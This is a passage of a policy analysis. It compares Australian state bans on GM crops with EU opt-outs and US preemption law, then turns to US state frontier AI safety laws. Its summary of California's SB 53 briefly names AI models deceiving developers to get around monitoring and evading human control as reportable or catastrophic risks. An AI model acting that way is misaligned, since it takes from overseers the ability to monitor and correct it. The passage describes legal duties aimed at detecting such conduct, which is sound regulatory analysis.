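The Regulator treats mixing of this kind as harmless, and Western Australia had repealed its ban by the time Ludlow spoke. The ban had protected organic growers by keeping the crop out, and the state did not replace that protection with a rule about who should pay.

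The federal government's agricultural economists studied the export risks of GM crops in 2003, and its Productivity Commission considered price premiums and segregation in 2016. Neither could set licence conditions, so their findings had no direct effect on where or how farmers grew the crops.

### Health fears behind marketing bans

Tribe disagrees with Reynolds about the Regulator but also doubts that the bans were only about marketing. Tribe thinks activists' claims that GM crops were unsafe worried state politicians most, and that threats from businesses were a less visible but powerful influence. Tribe calls Victoria's "GM-free stance" hypocritical because the state's dairy industry accepted some GM material in cattle feed.

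South Australia is a plainer example. Its ban was legally a marketing measure, but in March 2014 the state's agriculture minister, Leon Bignell, defended the policy by likening the health risks of GM crops to those of tobacco and asbestos.

Bans on marketing grounds could weaken risk assessment by keeping evidence from the Regulator. A state that believes a crop is dangerous can say so when it advises the Regulator, but a minister who can already ban the crop on marketing grounds has less reason to put the claim in a form that scientists can check. There is no sign that South Australia had strong evidence it failed to submit. Even so, the Regulator had no occasion to answer Bignell's comparison in a licence decision, and people who heard the comparison may have thought that the state and national governments disagreed about the science.

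### Assessments before and after the bans

The two canola assessments of 2003, which left out market effects and segregation, provide a starting point for comparison.

Reynolds found the same exclusions in later decisions, including some on other crops. The article cites nine applications in which the Regulator set aside marketing issues and eight in which it set aside segregation. All date from 2003 to 2007, when the canola bans were in force. The range of harms considered was already this narrow in Bayer's assessment and had not narrowed since.

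OGTR revised its general method, issuing versions of its framework in 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2013. The 2009 version gave more prominence to precaution and to the ethics committee. It also dropped the word "unique", but still limited the assessment to whether a plant's modified properties increased the risk. Reynolds found the old vocabulary still in use in the first three decisions after the 2009 version's release. Reynolds's account does not link these revisions to the bans.

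The licence conditions for GM canola do not seem to have become stricter either. Monsanto's 2003 licence was still current in 2026. The OGTR's 2024 assessment for placing the same canola on the GMO Register suggests that the regulator had grown more confident in the crop after sixteen years of commercial planting.

Reynolds's comparison ends in 2009 and concerns what the Regulator considered, so it doesn't show whether later applicants had to supply better data. The bans probably affected when some data arrived. *Regulation of GM Organisms for Invasive Species Control* describes how evidence normally accumulates in Australia. Results from contained research, overseas releases or similar organisms support small, confined trials, and those trials inform decisions about larger releases.

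The state bans left most of the risk assessment process unchanged. Every state except Tasmania allowed some trials of GM canola, according to Reynolds. But the bans delayed commercial planting by about four years. During that time the Regulator had no reports from local commercial fields and had to rely on trials and on experience from Canada and elsewhere.

This was a loss of evidence, but probably a small one. Canadian farmers had been growing the crop for years before Australian farmers, and nothing in the later Australian record led the Regulator to withdraw the licences.

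### Approvals under political pressure

The Regulator passed an early test of independence in 2003 by licensing both canolas despite the states' moratoria.

State ministers could also lawfully influence later decisions through the policy principles they issue jointly with the federal minister. According to Tribe, by 2014 the ministers had issued only one, the 2003 Principle on designated areas. So they had used this power to protect the states' bans but not to change the safety test.

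Approval counts give a rough idea of what happened next. *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries* (Spök, Sprink and colleagues, 2022) lists the GM plant "events" that each country authorised for commercial growing. An event is a single successful insertion of new genes, together with the plants descended from it.

| Events authorised for growing | Australia | Canada | United States |
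|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2002 | 7 | 57 | 94 |
| 2003 to 2021 | 49 | 87 | 90 |

Australia was far behind before the states banned canola and closed part of the gap afterwards. It authorised no events in 2004 or 2005 but seven in 2006 and 2007, while the main bans were still in force. The bans therefore do not appear to have deterred the Regulator from approving crops.

The approval counts are crude. Bayer's single licence covered seven canola lines, which inflates the 2003 total, and the American list omits some crosses between approved plants. Companies may also have held back applications for crops they could not sell, which would reduce approvals even if the Regulator's standards stayed the same.

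*Risk assessment and management of genetically modified organisms* (Linacre, Falck-Zepeda and colleagues, 2006) gives public perceptions of risk as one of two probable reasons for Australia's slow approvals. Since the gap opened before 2003, the same unease may have contributed to both the slow approvals and the bans.

### Who still read the assessments

Ross (2007), in *Providing "thoughtful feedback"*, used Bayer's application, the first for a commercial GM food crop in Australia, to study public participation. Ross describes the government's statements in support of participation as rhetorical, even though the public had several ways to contribute. The changes that officials listed after the consultation included no new licence condition, which gives some support to this criticism.

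Reynolds reports that submissions then declined, and that opponents of GM crops had almost stopped making them by 2009. Reynolds thinks they gave up because the Regulator ruled so many of their concerns out of scope. If so, the assessments lost some of their most determined critics.

The state bans might have contributed to a fall in letters to the Regulator, since a campaigner who could keep GM canola out by persuading a premier had less reason to write. The mix of applications also matters. Reynolds notes that opponents wrote more often about food crops, Monsanto, and plants that tolerate herbicides or resist insects, so a run of applications for carnations would attract few letters whatever the system.

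The size of the decline is also uncertain. Reynolds gives 127 as the largest number of submissions in the early contentious cases, but Bayer's draft plan drew 256 written submissions in addition to the campaign letters. The two figures may count different things.

Scrutiny continued outside the formal process. In 2006 the academics Charles Lawson and Richard Hindmarsh published a critique of a decision to license GM canola, arguing that the Regulator's scientific language concealed value judgements. State reviews added little such scrutiny. The New South Wales and Victorian reviews left safety out, and Anderson's *Independent Review* had similar terms of reference. South Australia's earlier review covered safety, but Reynolds describes it as a relatively small consultation.

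### What the 2018 review said about the bans

The governments that run the gene technology scheme review it periodically, and the bans come up each time. The Allen Consulting Group (2011) called the Regulator's system rigorous and highly transparent, but thought some aspects of the states' implementation needed attention. Australian governments generally supported these findings in a joint response.

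*The Third Review of the National Gene Technology Scheme* (Department of Health, 2018) found the scheme credible and the Regulator independent, although some participants had no confidence in the Regulator's independence or in the expert committees' advice.

The department found the economic evidence on the bans inconsistent and left the decision to the states. Some participants wanted ministers to revoke the 2003 Principle so that a national licence would override the bans. The department answered that the state laws would remain in place, and that revoking the Principle would only make it less clear which law prevailed. It also saw merit in checking whether restrictions such as South Australia's transport limits went beyond marketing.

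The review lists many complaints from opponents of the bans, who said that the bans discouraged investment, made the national scheme less effective and encouraged shoppers to equate "non-GM" with "safer and greener". None of the listed complaints is that a ban had changed how the Regulator assessed a risk, although opponents had good reason to raise such an effect if they had noticed one.

The department also considered whether the Regulator should weigh a crop's benefits. It recommended against this, partly because participants feared that weak or speculative estimates would undermine the scientific basis of decisions. It thought the states and territories would need to take a position before benefits could count. Reynolds would probably see this as another case of one body leaving the question to another.

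The Legislative and Governance Forum on Gene Technology (2018), the ministers' joint meeting, endorsed the review in October 2018 and agreed to keep the scheme's scientific basis. Ministers from South Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory, the three jurisdictions with active bans, all attended. Endorsing a report is easy for a minister, but it shows that a government could keep its ban while publicly supporting the national Regulator.

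### Surveys of public trust

Market research for the Department of Health's review found that most Australians had never heard of the moratorium laws, so most could not have taken the bans as a sign that the Regulator was unreliable. Almost three quarters believed that Australia permitted GM crops, and many wrongly assumed that ordinary fruit and vegetables were GM.

Surveys from around the time the bans began and first ended show little change in opinion on GM food. Tribe cites surveys from 2001, 2005 and 2007 in which opinion was about evenly divided, with only about 8 per cent strongly opposed in the later two. A 2014 study of more than ten years of surveys found no major lasting change. Support dipped in years of heavy media coverage, so a well-publicised dispute over a state ban might have reduced it for a while. People who trusted scientists and regulators were more positive about GM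 food. But these surveys mostly measured attitudes to the technology, and trust could have changed even while those attitudes were stable.

The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Community attitudes to gene technology* (2017) found high trust in the Office (OGTR) compared with other regulators. Respondents were evenly split on whether farmers should grow GM crops in their state or territory, with 36 per cent in favour, 36 per cent against and the rest unsure. Many Australians therefore seem to have trusted OGTR without wanting the crops.

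The next three surveys cover the end of South Australia's mainland ban in 2020. Their figures come from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Community attitudes 2021 report* (2021) and Donnelly, Cormick and Jobson's *Community attitudes towards gene technology* (2024).

| Percentage of respondents | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust OGTR's information on gene technology | 60 | 74 | 69 |
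| Support genetic modification in general | 33 | 39 | 38 |

Trust in OGTR rose by 14 points between the surveys before and after the ban ended, but the pandemic is a more likely explanation than the end of the ban. Trust in other scientific and medical bodies was also high in 2021 and then fell. By 2024 it had dropped 13 points for the medicines regulator and eight for CSIRO, the national science agency, neither of which had anything to do with crop bans. OGTR's five-point fall was not statistically significant.

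South Australia has only about 7 per cent of the country's population, so even a large change there would barely move a national average. A better test would compare South Australians with people in other states before and after 2020. It would still have to account for low awareness, since only 17 per cent of respondents in 2024 recognised the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator when interviewers named it.

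### The missing comparison

The record fits the view that the bans left risk assessment largely unchanged, but it can't prove this, because assessment might have become stronger or weaker without the opt-out. The Regulator might have faced a political fight over every food crop and become more cautious, or state governments might have demanded that the national assessment include trade and the interests of organic farmers.

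Australian evidence alone can't show whether the bans strengthened or weakened risk assessment, because one Regulator licenses crops for the whole country. Queensland had no ban, but it had the same kind of assessment as states with bans.

A useful foreign comparison would be a country with a similar safety law, similar crops and similar public attitudes, but no regional right to opt out. None of the obvious candidates fits well. The United States divides regulation among three agencies, whose powers depend on whether a plant involves a pest, a pesticide or food. New Zealand is close to Australia in many ways and has no states, but according to Spök and colleagues it had not authorised any GM plant for commercial growing by 2021, so it had no commercial canola approval to compare with Australia's.

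## European opt-outs and American preemption for GM crops

The European Union (EU) and the United States had much the same dispute over GM crops as Australia but settled it differently. In the EU, national governments vote on whether to allow each crop anywhere in the Union, and since 2015 they have been able to opt out within their own territory. The United States has no clause like section 21 of Australia's Gene Technology Act, so American courts have had to decide which local bans are valid.

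### How the EU approves a GM crop

A company needs EU authorisation before farmers can sow its GM seed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, assesses each crop's risks to health and the environment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it.

Governments need a qualified majority to pass or reject the draft, which now means at least 55 per cent of the countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. If there is no majority either way, they vote again. If the second vote also produces no majority, the Commission may adopt its own proposal or reject it, according to Inf'OGM, a French news service on GM crops.

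Applications to grow GM crops have tended to stall at this stage. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed an insect-resistant maize called 1507 and only five supported it, but the opponents fell short of the weighted majority then needed to reject it. The Commission could have approved the maize anyway but did not. Governments that disliked a crop had little reason to compromise, since they could vote no and leave the Commission to take the blame for an approval.

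Approval is also slow and expensive, taking six years on average and costing €11 million to €17 million, according to *Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market* (Menz, Modrzejewski and colleagues, 2020). The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety* lists only two GM crops ever authorised for cultivation: Monsanto's MON810 maize in 1998 and a potato in 2010. Farmers stopped growing the potato, which was bred for industrial starch, after a year or so. MON810, which makes its own insecticide, covered 1.35 per cent of the EU's maize area in 2012, according to EUbusiness, and about nine-tenths of that area was in Spain.

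Most governments did not want even that one crop. Before 2015 they could ban an authorised crop only through safeguard clauses, emergency measures or a treaty procedure, all of which required a scientific case about health or the environment. EUbusiness names eight countries that used safeguard measures against MON810, including Austria, Germany, Italy and Poland. A government worried about its organic farmers or its landscape therefore had to argue that EFSA had missed a danger. Australian states could avoid making such an argument by banning a crop on marketing grounds.

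### The two routes out

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave European governments a similar opt-out. According to its preamble, national objections were not only about safety, and letting countries refuse a crop at home would probably improve the authorisation process. The directive gives countries two ways to opt out.

The first way to opt out goes through the company. While an application or renewal is pending, a government can demand that the authorisation exclude all or part of its territory. It has until 45 days after EFSA's opinion to make the demand. The Commission passes the demand to the applicant, who has 30 days to reply. If the applicant doesn't reply, the authorisation excludes that territory. Brégeon, a Commission official, notes in the slides *Directive (EU) 2015/412* that the government doesn't have to give a reason.

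If the applicant insists on its original territory, or if the government missed the deadline, the second route is a national ban. This one does require reasons. The directive lists seven grounds:

- environmental policy
- town and country planning
- land use
- socioeconomic impacts
- keeping GM material out of other products
- agricultural policy
- public policy, which a government can use only together with another ground

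The words "such as" before the list suggest that other compelling grounds could qualify. The ban must be proportionate, must not discriminate against foreign products, and must "in no case, conflict with the environmental risk assessment".

Governments must take care to meet that last condition, because one of the permitted grounds is environmental. If EFSA has found that a maize does not endanger butterflies, a government could not ban the maize to protect them. It could ban it to preserve a traditional kind of mountain farming that keeps meadows open, since EFSA never assessed that. The directive calls such reasons "distinct from and complementary to" the safety assessment. Other examples in the preamble are cultural traditions, seed purity, and the impracticality of keeping GM and non-GM crops apart on small islands, which is similar to the case for Kangaroo Island.

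The government must send its draft ban to the Commission and wait 75 days before adopting it. During that time it must make sure nobody plants the crop. The Commission can comment, but the government may ignore the comments and adopt the ban as drafted. The ban can last as long as the EU authorisation does.

Both routes cover cultivation only. A country that bans GM maize from its fields must still let in GM maize that the EU has authorised for food or animal feed. The directive also deals with borders, which Australia's section 21 does not. Since April 2017, countries that grow a GM crop have had to take measures to keep it from contaminating neighbouring countries that ban it, unless geography makes this unnecessary.

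### Nineteen countries opted out

Because MON810 was already authorised, the directive gave governments from 2 April to 3 October 2015 to demand exclusion from existing authorisations and pending applications. The Commission told Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, that 19 member states had done so by the deadline. Belgium's demand covered only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom's covered Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not England. By Inf'OGM's count, 18 member states had obtained an exclusion by the end of the year.

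Regions had to go through their national governments to exclude GM crops. Grossman's 2009 comparison of American and European law, *Protecting Health, Environment and Agriculture*, cites a campaign group's count of 289 European regions and 4,567 local governments that had declared themselves GM-free or wanted to restrict GM crops. Very few of those declarations led to a region getting its own exclusion.

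Monsanto did not insist on its original territory for MON810, so the Commission met the demands by removing the excluded areas from the authorisation. Monsanto had little to lose, because none of the five countries then growing GM maize opted out. AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015) concluded that nothing would change in the fields.

Austria, Germany, Greece, Hungary and Poland had all banned MON810 through safeguard measures, and all five demanded exclusion in 2015. The directive required no justification for these requests, so the five governments no longer had to defend disputed claims about safety.

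The opt-out did not end the delays in approvals. MON810's renewal is the best example. According to Inf'OGM, the Commission took eight years after EFSA's opinion on renewing it for cultivation to put a proposal to the member states. (Inf'OGM dates the opinion to 2019, which must be a slip for 2009, because it places the exclusions of 2015 within those eight years.) The governments voted in 2017 and again produced no majority for or against. That year the Commission renewed MON810 for food and feed, but "with the exception of cultivation", in a decision published on EUR-Lex. Farmers could keep planting the maize under the old authorisation while the renewal was pending.

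By 2020, Menz and colleagues found, only Spain and Portugal still grew a GM crop in the EU. The Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia had also grown MON810 maize in 2012, but only on about 3,500 hectares in total. Their farmers seem to have stopped growing it without a government opt-out, so bans were not the only limit on GM maize.

The directive's effect on approvals was always doubtful because it did not change the voting rules. A country that had excluded its own territory could still vote on whether Spain could plant the crop. Its government no longer had a practical reason to vote no, but voters who disliked GM crops were unlikely to approve of a yes vote. Unlike European governments, Australian states could refuse a crop but had no vote on its licence, so New South Wales could not stop Queensland from growing it.

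On the other side, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament doubted in 2015 that the opt-outs were legally secure and feared that biotechnology companies would challenge governments in court. It also objected that the EU was still approving GM products on the basis of flawed risk assessments. Opt-outs don't change how the EU assesses risk, and they may reduce the pressure to improve it, since the governments most likely to demand better assessments have already protected their own fields.

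Winter (2016), in *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants*, was more hopeful and thought the idea could lead the way in changing European and even global free-trade principles. The EU let countries restrict planting but not imports, which reduced the risk of the kind of trade dispute that had worried Australia's federal lawyers.

### What governments can refuse under the gene-editing rules

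In June 2026 the EU changed which plants the opt-out covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) applies to plants that breeders have altered at chosen places in the DNA, or with genes from plants they could have crossed through conventional breeding. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as the two canolas that Australia licensed in 2003, stay under the older GM rules, including the opt-out.

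The regulation divides the new plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and an annex limits the number and size of their genetic changes. EU rules on GM organisms will not apply to these plants, so governments will not be able to use the 2015 opt-out to keep them off farms. All other new plants fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and governments can still refuse to allow their cultivation.

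A plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or to produce a known insecticide also falls into category 2, however small the change. Countries could therefore still ban an edited canola that tolerated glyphosate, but they might not be able to ban one edited to resist a fungus.

Governments keep some say over which plants count as category 1. When a breeder wants to run a field trial, one country's authority has 30 working days to check whether the plant meets the criteria. The other countries and the Commission then have 20 days to object, but only on whether the plant meets those criteria. If anybody objects, the Commission consults EFSA and decides. The member states' committee only advises on this decision, so a split vote can't block a category 1 plant the way one blocked maize 1507. The regulation treats the check as a technical matter that involves no risk assessment.

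Some protections for non-GM growers survive. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants for now, but an unavoidable trace will not breach the organic rules. This spares them the kind of loss Steve Marsh suffered in Western Australia. Governments may take measures to keep the plants out of organic farming where needed, particularly on islands. Seed must carry the label "NGT-1", and ordinary seed law still lets a country prohibit a particular variety under narrow conditions.

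According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the existing GM rules cover all these plants until then. European governments can therefore still refuse any gene-edited crop that would need a GM authorisation, but in 2028 they will lose that power over category 1 plants. Tasmania voluntarily gave up a similar power in April 2026, when it stopped regulating the simplest gene-edited plants.

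### Three American agencies and no single licence

The United States never created a gene technology regulator. A 1986 policy, the Coordinated Framework, treated GM products as not fundamentally different from others and divided them among existing agencies by use. As Grossman summarises it, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks that a GM plant is safe to grow, the Environmental Protection Agency that it is safe for the environment, and the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe to eat. States have no statutory role in these reviews, though the USDA notifies them of field trials.

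The USDA matters most in a dispute about planting. It regulates GM crops under the Plant Protection Act of 2000, a law for controlling weeds and organisms that damage plants. The department treated nearly every GM plant as a possible "plant pest", because breeders usually insert genes using *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that infects plants. A developer needed the department's permission for field trials, and could then petition to have the plant deregulated by showing that it was no more likely to act as a pest than its ordinary counterpart.

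Once the USDA deregulates a crop, it no longer has jurisdiction over that crop under the Act. The Australian Regulator, by contrast, can still change or cancel a licence after issuing it.

### *Atay v. County of Maui*

Hawaii's climate allows several crops a year, which made the islands popular with seed companies for testing and multiplying GM corn. In November 2014 voters in Maui County passed an initiative that banned growing or testing GM plants, over the opposition of the mayor and council. It was stricter than most of the Australian bans, covering field trials and even GM papaya trees in home gardens. Fines started at $10,000 and rose to $50,000 for repeat violations, each day counted as a separate violation, and offenders could go to prison for up to a year. The county could lift the ban only after a study of its health and environmental effects, a public hearing and a two-thirds vote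 of the council.

Monsanto and other opponents sued within days. The county agreed not to enforce the ordinance while the case was pending, so the ban never took effect. Residents who had campaigned for it had to defend it themselves. A district court struck it down in June 2015. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii and much of the western United States, upheld the result on narrower grounds in November 2016 in *Atay v. County of Maui*, an opinion written by Callahan (2016).

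American courts recognise two main kinds of preemption. Preemption is express when Congress wrote a clause saying which state or local laws it displaces. It is implied when a court infers from the rest of the law that Congress displaced them, because nobody could obey both laws, the state or local law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for others. In *Atay*, whether federal law preempted the local ban depended on whether the USDA still regulated the plant. Courts would use the same categories for a conflict between federal and state AI laws.

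**Plants still under federal control.** The Plant Protection Act has an express preemption clause, which Callahan read as applying when three conditions are met. The local law must regulate movement in interstate commerce, it must aim to control a plant pest or noxious weed, and the USDA must already regulate that pest or weed. The first condition covers more than shipments across state lines, because the Act defines movement to include release into the environment, and seed and pollen travel. The third was met because the department regulated experimental GM plants as pests.

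The residents' strongest argument concerned the second condition. They said they wanted to prevent pesticide drift and the contamination of organic crops, neither of which counts as plant pest damage under the Act. Callahan answered that their reasons did not matter. The ordinance was meant to control plants that the USDA regulated as pests, and if a different motive could save it, any county could avoid the clause by writing a different motive into its law. Federal law therefore preempted the ban on field trials and other regulated plants.

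The Act allows the Secretary of Agriculture to exempt a state or county that shows a "special need", but Maui never asked for an exemption. Such an exemption is the closest thing in the Act to an opt-out, though the federal government decides whether to grant it.

The express preemption clause did not cover crops that the USDA had deregulated, so the companies argued for implied preemption. They said a county ban on crops the department had cleared frustrated Congress's aim of helping trade in harmless plants.

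Callahan rejected this for several reasons. Congress had written an express clause and could have made it wider. The companies could point to no federal rule that the ban contradicted. Their argument would also have led to the odd result that a county could restrict an ordinary crop but not one the government had once suspected of being a pest. And the USDA had no power over the economic harm that stray GM pollen does to other farmers, so a complete federal override would have left nobody able to deal with it. Callahan gave little weight to a 1984 White House document that praised "national consistency" in biotechnology, because this was a passing remark in a policy proposal without the force of law.

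US federal law therefore left states and counties free to ban commercial GM crops. This gave them most of the power that Australian states had, with fewer limits on their reasons for a ban.

**State law.** Maui still lost, because Hawaii's counties have only the powers that the state gives them. A county law is preempted if it covers the same subject as a comprehensive state scheme that the legislature meant to be uniform and exclusive. Hawaii has five chapters of law on harmful plants, which cover imports, seed sales, weeds, quarantine and invasive species. None of them mentions GM crops, and the state's Department of Agriculture had made no rule about GM contamination. Callahan held that the department's power to make one was enough.

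This part of the decision is harder to accept than the rest. On federal preemption, the court objected to leaving a regulatory gap that nobody could fill. Yet its reading of Hawaiian law barred the counties from filling a gap that the state could fill but had not. The reasoning may still be correct, since a state is entitled to reserve a subject for itself and regulate it lightly.

The same judges decided two companion cases that day. In Hawaii County's case, the Ninth Circuit (2016) again found that federal law displaced part of the ordinance on GM plants and state law displaced all of it. Under Hawaii's own test, state law also displaced Kauai County's ordinance, which covered pesticides as well as GM plants, according to Gravel2Gavel's *9th Circuit Holds Hawaii County Ordinances Regulating Genetically-Engineered Plants*.

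On the mainland, too, whether a county ban survives has depended largely on the state. Voters in Mendocino County, California, banned GM crops in 2004. Oregon's legislature barred local governments from regulating seed in 2013, but exempted Jackson County, which had already scheduled a vote. Jackson's voters passed a ban the next year and it stayed in force, but a court struck down a similar ban in neighbouring Josephine County.

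Under *Atay*, the reach of the express preemption clause depends on the USDA's own rules, so when the department regulates fewer GM plants, the clause protects fewer from local bans. The department exempted many more GM plants from regulation in 2020, but a federal court threw out those rules in December 2024 and restored the old ones.

### Vermont's label and the federal one

Vermont regulated the labelling of GM food rather than the growing of GM crops. In May 2014 it passed a law requiring food made with genetic engineering to be labelled as such on the package from 1 July 2016, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The law was unconditional, unlike the earlier labelling laws in Connecticut and Maine, which would take effect only if enough neighbouring states passed similar ones.

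Food manufacturers sued, largely on free speech grounds, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend Vermont's labelling requirement. Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, and packaging products separately for one small state is inconvenient when warehouses serve several. In early 2016, Campbell's, General Mills and others announced that they would label their products nationwide. A state crop ban could not have had this effect because it applies only within the state.

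The industry asked Congress for a national rule to replace Vermont's. The House of Representatives had already voted for a voluntary label, but the Senate would not pass one. Congress compromised on mandatory disclosure under the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which President Obama signed into law on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

The federal law's express preemption clause is much broader than the one in *Atay*. States may not require GM food labels that differ from the federal one, or any GM labels on seed. They can still adopt an identical requirement and provide their own remedies for violations.

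The clause displaced Vermont's law immediately, but the USDA did not issue its labeling rules until December 2018 or make them compulsory until January 2022. This left five and a half years without a mandatory federal label, during which states could not require their own.

The federal replacement was also weaker than Vermont's law, which required words on the package. It let companies use words, a symbol or a digital link that shoppers scan with a phone, and the USDA added a text-message option. The official term became "bioengineered", which few shoppers knew. Highly refined foods, such as sugar or oil from GM crops, needed no disclosure if tests could not detect the modified DNA. The rules allowed up to 5 per cent unintended GM material in each ingredient, while Vermont had allowed 0.9 per cent of the whole product. The USDA can audit a company and publish the results, but it cannot fine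 the company or recall its food for a missing label.

The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, and retailers led by Natural Grocers challenged the rules in court. In September 2022 a federal judge in California held the text message option unlawful. Congress had told the USDA to study whether shoppers could use digital links. The study found that many could not, and the judge ruled that adding text messages did not solve the problem. But he left the rule in force while the department reconsidered it, and upheld both the word "bioengineered" and the exemption for refined foods. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected the department's reason for exempting refined foods but accepted the word "bioengineered".

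Litigation has been slowly strengthening the federal standard, but it has not restored Vermont's law. The preemption clause applies regardless of how good the federal rules are. A state that thinks them inadequate can only lobby Congress or the USDA, or support someone else's lawsuit.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Australia | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds for refusing a crop | Marketing | None needed if the company agrees; otherwise a broad list that excludes assessed risks | Regulated plants: no local ban without a federal exemption. Deregulated crops: no federal list of grounds |
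| Who decides | State parliament or minister | National government, after asking the company or notifying the Commission | State legislature, or a county if the state lets it; courts settle disputes |
| Central safety finding | Stands, and the licence stays national | EFSA's opinion stands, but the authorisation shrinks or may never come | Stands, but ends federal protection from local bans |

Australia has the narrowest grounds on paper, but the practical difference from Europe is smaller than it looks, because an Australian state does not have to prove its marketing claim and a European government using the first route does not have to make any claim. Europe's broad list has the clear advantage of letting governments be honest about their reasons. A European government can say openly that it is protecting a landscape or a way of farming, whereas South Australia's agriculture minister defended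 a marketing ban by comparing GM crops to asbestos. But a European government still cannot openly justify a ban by saying that EFSA is wrong, so if it holds that view, it has as much reason as an Australian state to cite a different ground.

The reasons for a ban matter least under American law. Callahan refused to consider Maui's motives for banning regulated plants, and federal law gave no reason to consider them for deregulated ones. This removes the incentive to disguise a safety objection as a commercial one. But a state could ban a deregulated crop because it disbelieved the federal scientists, which neither of the other systems is meant to allow.

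The American arrangement is also the least predictable. A European government knows within 30 days whether the company objects, and an Australian state could rely on a clause written to allow opt-outs. Maui's voters, by contrast, waited two years for the appeals court to rule that their county had lacked the power to pass the ban.

All three systems leave the scientists' safety findings unchanged but attach different consequences to them. In Australia, the national licence outlasted most of the state bans, so farmers needed no new assessment when those bans ended. A European country that wants to reverse its opt-out can ask to rejoin the authorised area without the company's consent. It also avoids a new assessment, but only if the EU has already authorised the crop, which it usually has not.

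The American result is the strangest, because a county cannot ban a GM plant in a field trial while the USDA is still studying its risks, but a state can ban it once the department finds that it is no more of a pest than an ordinary plant. This follows from a law that Congress wrote to control pests, not to decide who may refuse a harmless crop. American farmers still planted GM seed on almost all their corn and soybean land, because the states where they grow most of these crops did not want to ban it.

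## State AI laws and federal attempts to override them

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a state law. Congress could override those laws by statute, as it did with Vermont's GM labeling law. Members of both parties have drafted bills to do so, but none has passed.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

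California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. It also covers risks from using the model inside the company and the security of the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

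The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

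With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far it involved outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident can count even if nobody is hurt. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

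Without state approval, a company can release any model that its own framework allows, though the state can penalise it for breaking its promises or misleading the public. A GM crop in Australia, by contrast, needs permission before release.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York kept some features of its own, including a new office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules under the Act and a requirement that large developers keep the state informed about who owns them.

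From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying with its law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither of the other two states requires this.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in final form | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
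| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The reporting deadlines and penalties come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal draft.

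Lawyers disagree about whether these three laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes them as substantially harmonised and thinks they have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models there and everywhere else. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

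The second description fits better so far. When a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law, people in every state can read it, much as food manufacturers put Vermont's label on packages across the country. The laws could still diverge, particularly if New York's new office writes demanding rules or another state copies Illinois's audit requirement and adds to it.

California has also overridden its own cities and counties through SB 53, which displaces any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 does this expressly, whereas the Ninth Circuit had to infer a similar result from Hawaii's plant laws in the Maui case.

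### Laws on what people do with AI

Many more state laws cover particular uses of AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Connecticut requires employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI. Other states have rules on deepfakes and chatbots. The legal news site JD Supra lists California, Colorado, Texas, New York and Florida among the states whose AI laws took effect or expanded in 2026.

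Some laws are hard to place in either group because they regulate developers but aren't about catastrophes. California's AB 2013 requires developers of all sizes to post summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.

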